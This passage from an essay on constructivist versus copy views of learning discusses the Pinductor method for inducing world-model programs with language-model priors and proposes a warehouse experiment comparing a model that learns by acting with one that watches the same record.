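When a model does well in a new environment, it may be remembering a similar one. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate how much of the success comes from memory and how much from learning in the new environment. Its method, Pinductor, gives a language model a description of a task, the names of the things that can appear in it, and ten recorded attempts. The language model writes a program that predicts what each action will do and what the agent will then see. Another program checks these predictions against the records and returns the worst failures, and the language model revises its code. A planner then uses the revised program to act for three episodes, and the language model revises it further along the way.

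Most of the tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds that has been public since 2018, so the language model may well have read about them or seen their code. Recall was apparently not enough, because a planner that used a single draft from the model won 8% of the time in a world with lava and 5% in one with four rooms. With the full procedure, it won 83% and 80% of the time.

Recall still mattered, since performance fell when Six and colleagues withheld information about what things in the environment were. Replacing the names of object classes with generic labels, however, made no detectable difference to the programs. Prior knowledge seems to have suggested plausible rules, and checking them against observations picked out the ones that worked. This is consistent with Piaget's picture of a learner who changes existing schemes when something doesn't fit them, but it is equally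 consistent with the copy view, because the program improves as its predictions come to match the world.

The comparison also doesn't show that acting caused the improvement. The first round of checking used recorded attempts, and a matched learner could have done the rest from a recording of the three episodes. A single draft is an unreliable sample, too. When the researchers sent the same request for a model of another task fifty times, 36% of the replies were exactly right.

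The most interesting failure occurs on that task, in which an agent moves a gripper along a row of stacked blocks and can see only the stack in front of it. The ten recordings don't determine what the gripper does at the end of the row, so the language model has to guess. The agent could have found out by acting, as with the swapped keys on the five-position line, but acting did not reliably correct a wrong guess. Six and colleagues attribute part of the method's lower success rate on this task to that single rule. Being able to act isn't enough if the agent doesn't try the action that would expose its error, or if its observations don't make the error clear.

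### A missing experiment

Very little of this evidence is about text-only models. The systems that explored AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3 all had some training by acting, as did the language models that Six and colleagues used. The base models in *From Word to World* were much closer to text-only, but they never had to explore. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, Chinchilla had to experiment, but only in a small task with worked examples in the prompt.

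The missing experiment would take the three networks from the earlier warehouse comparison and give them new rules to discover. Suppose a program can generate thousands of small warehouses with different rules. One copy of a text-only model learns by acting in some of them, and another copy, the watcher, learns from the full record of that training. The original model receives only a few worked examples so that it knows how to give commands. All three then take the following test:

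1. Each model enters a warehouse whose rules appeared in no training warehouse. For example, a door might lock only behind someone carrying a box. The model has 50 actions to explore and no goal.
2. Before each action, it writes down what it expects to happen.
3. After 25 actions, the program changes one rule without warning.
4. The model then gets tasks it didn't know about in advance, such as reaching a certain room, or predicting which doors would lock on a route it has never taken.
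5. In a second set of warehouses, each model reads a record of another model's exploration before it attempts the tasks.

The written predictions would show whether a model detected the changed rule and how many times it failed before changing its predictions and plans. The final step would distinguish a model's ability to choose good experiments from its ability to draw the right conclusions from them.

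On the copy view, the watcher should do as well as the model that acted, because both learned from the same experience. Both might beat the original, which was trained on much less text about warehouses. Constructivists should expect the model that acted to do better than the watcher when the rules are new, even if the two predict equally well in the old warehouses. In particular, the model that acted should test its predictions more often and stop using a failed rule sooner.

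Suppose the model that acted does better when each model explores for itself, but the model that watched does just as well when both read the same record. Acting would then have taught the first model how to investigate, but not how to understand the results better. That would support a more modest constructivism about skill. If both models notice that the rule has changed but keep predicting from the old one, as the models in AutumnBench tended to do, that result would not follow from either view.

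If the model that acted did better, researchers would still need the controls described earlier to rule out the type of feedback and the choice of examples as the cause.

The original model is the hardest to test fairly. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that base models still do poorly even on its first, non-interactive puzzles, so a text-only model might fail in the warehouse because it hasn't learned to reason at length rather than because it has never acted. The comparison with the watcher therefore matters more. An older starting model may also be better, because newer base models such as AliceAI's have already been trained on records of other models at work.
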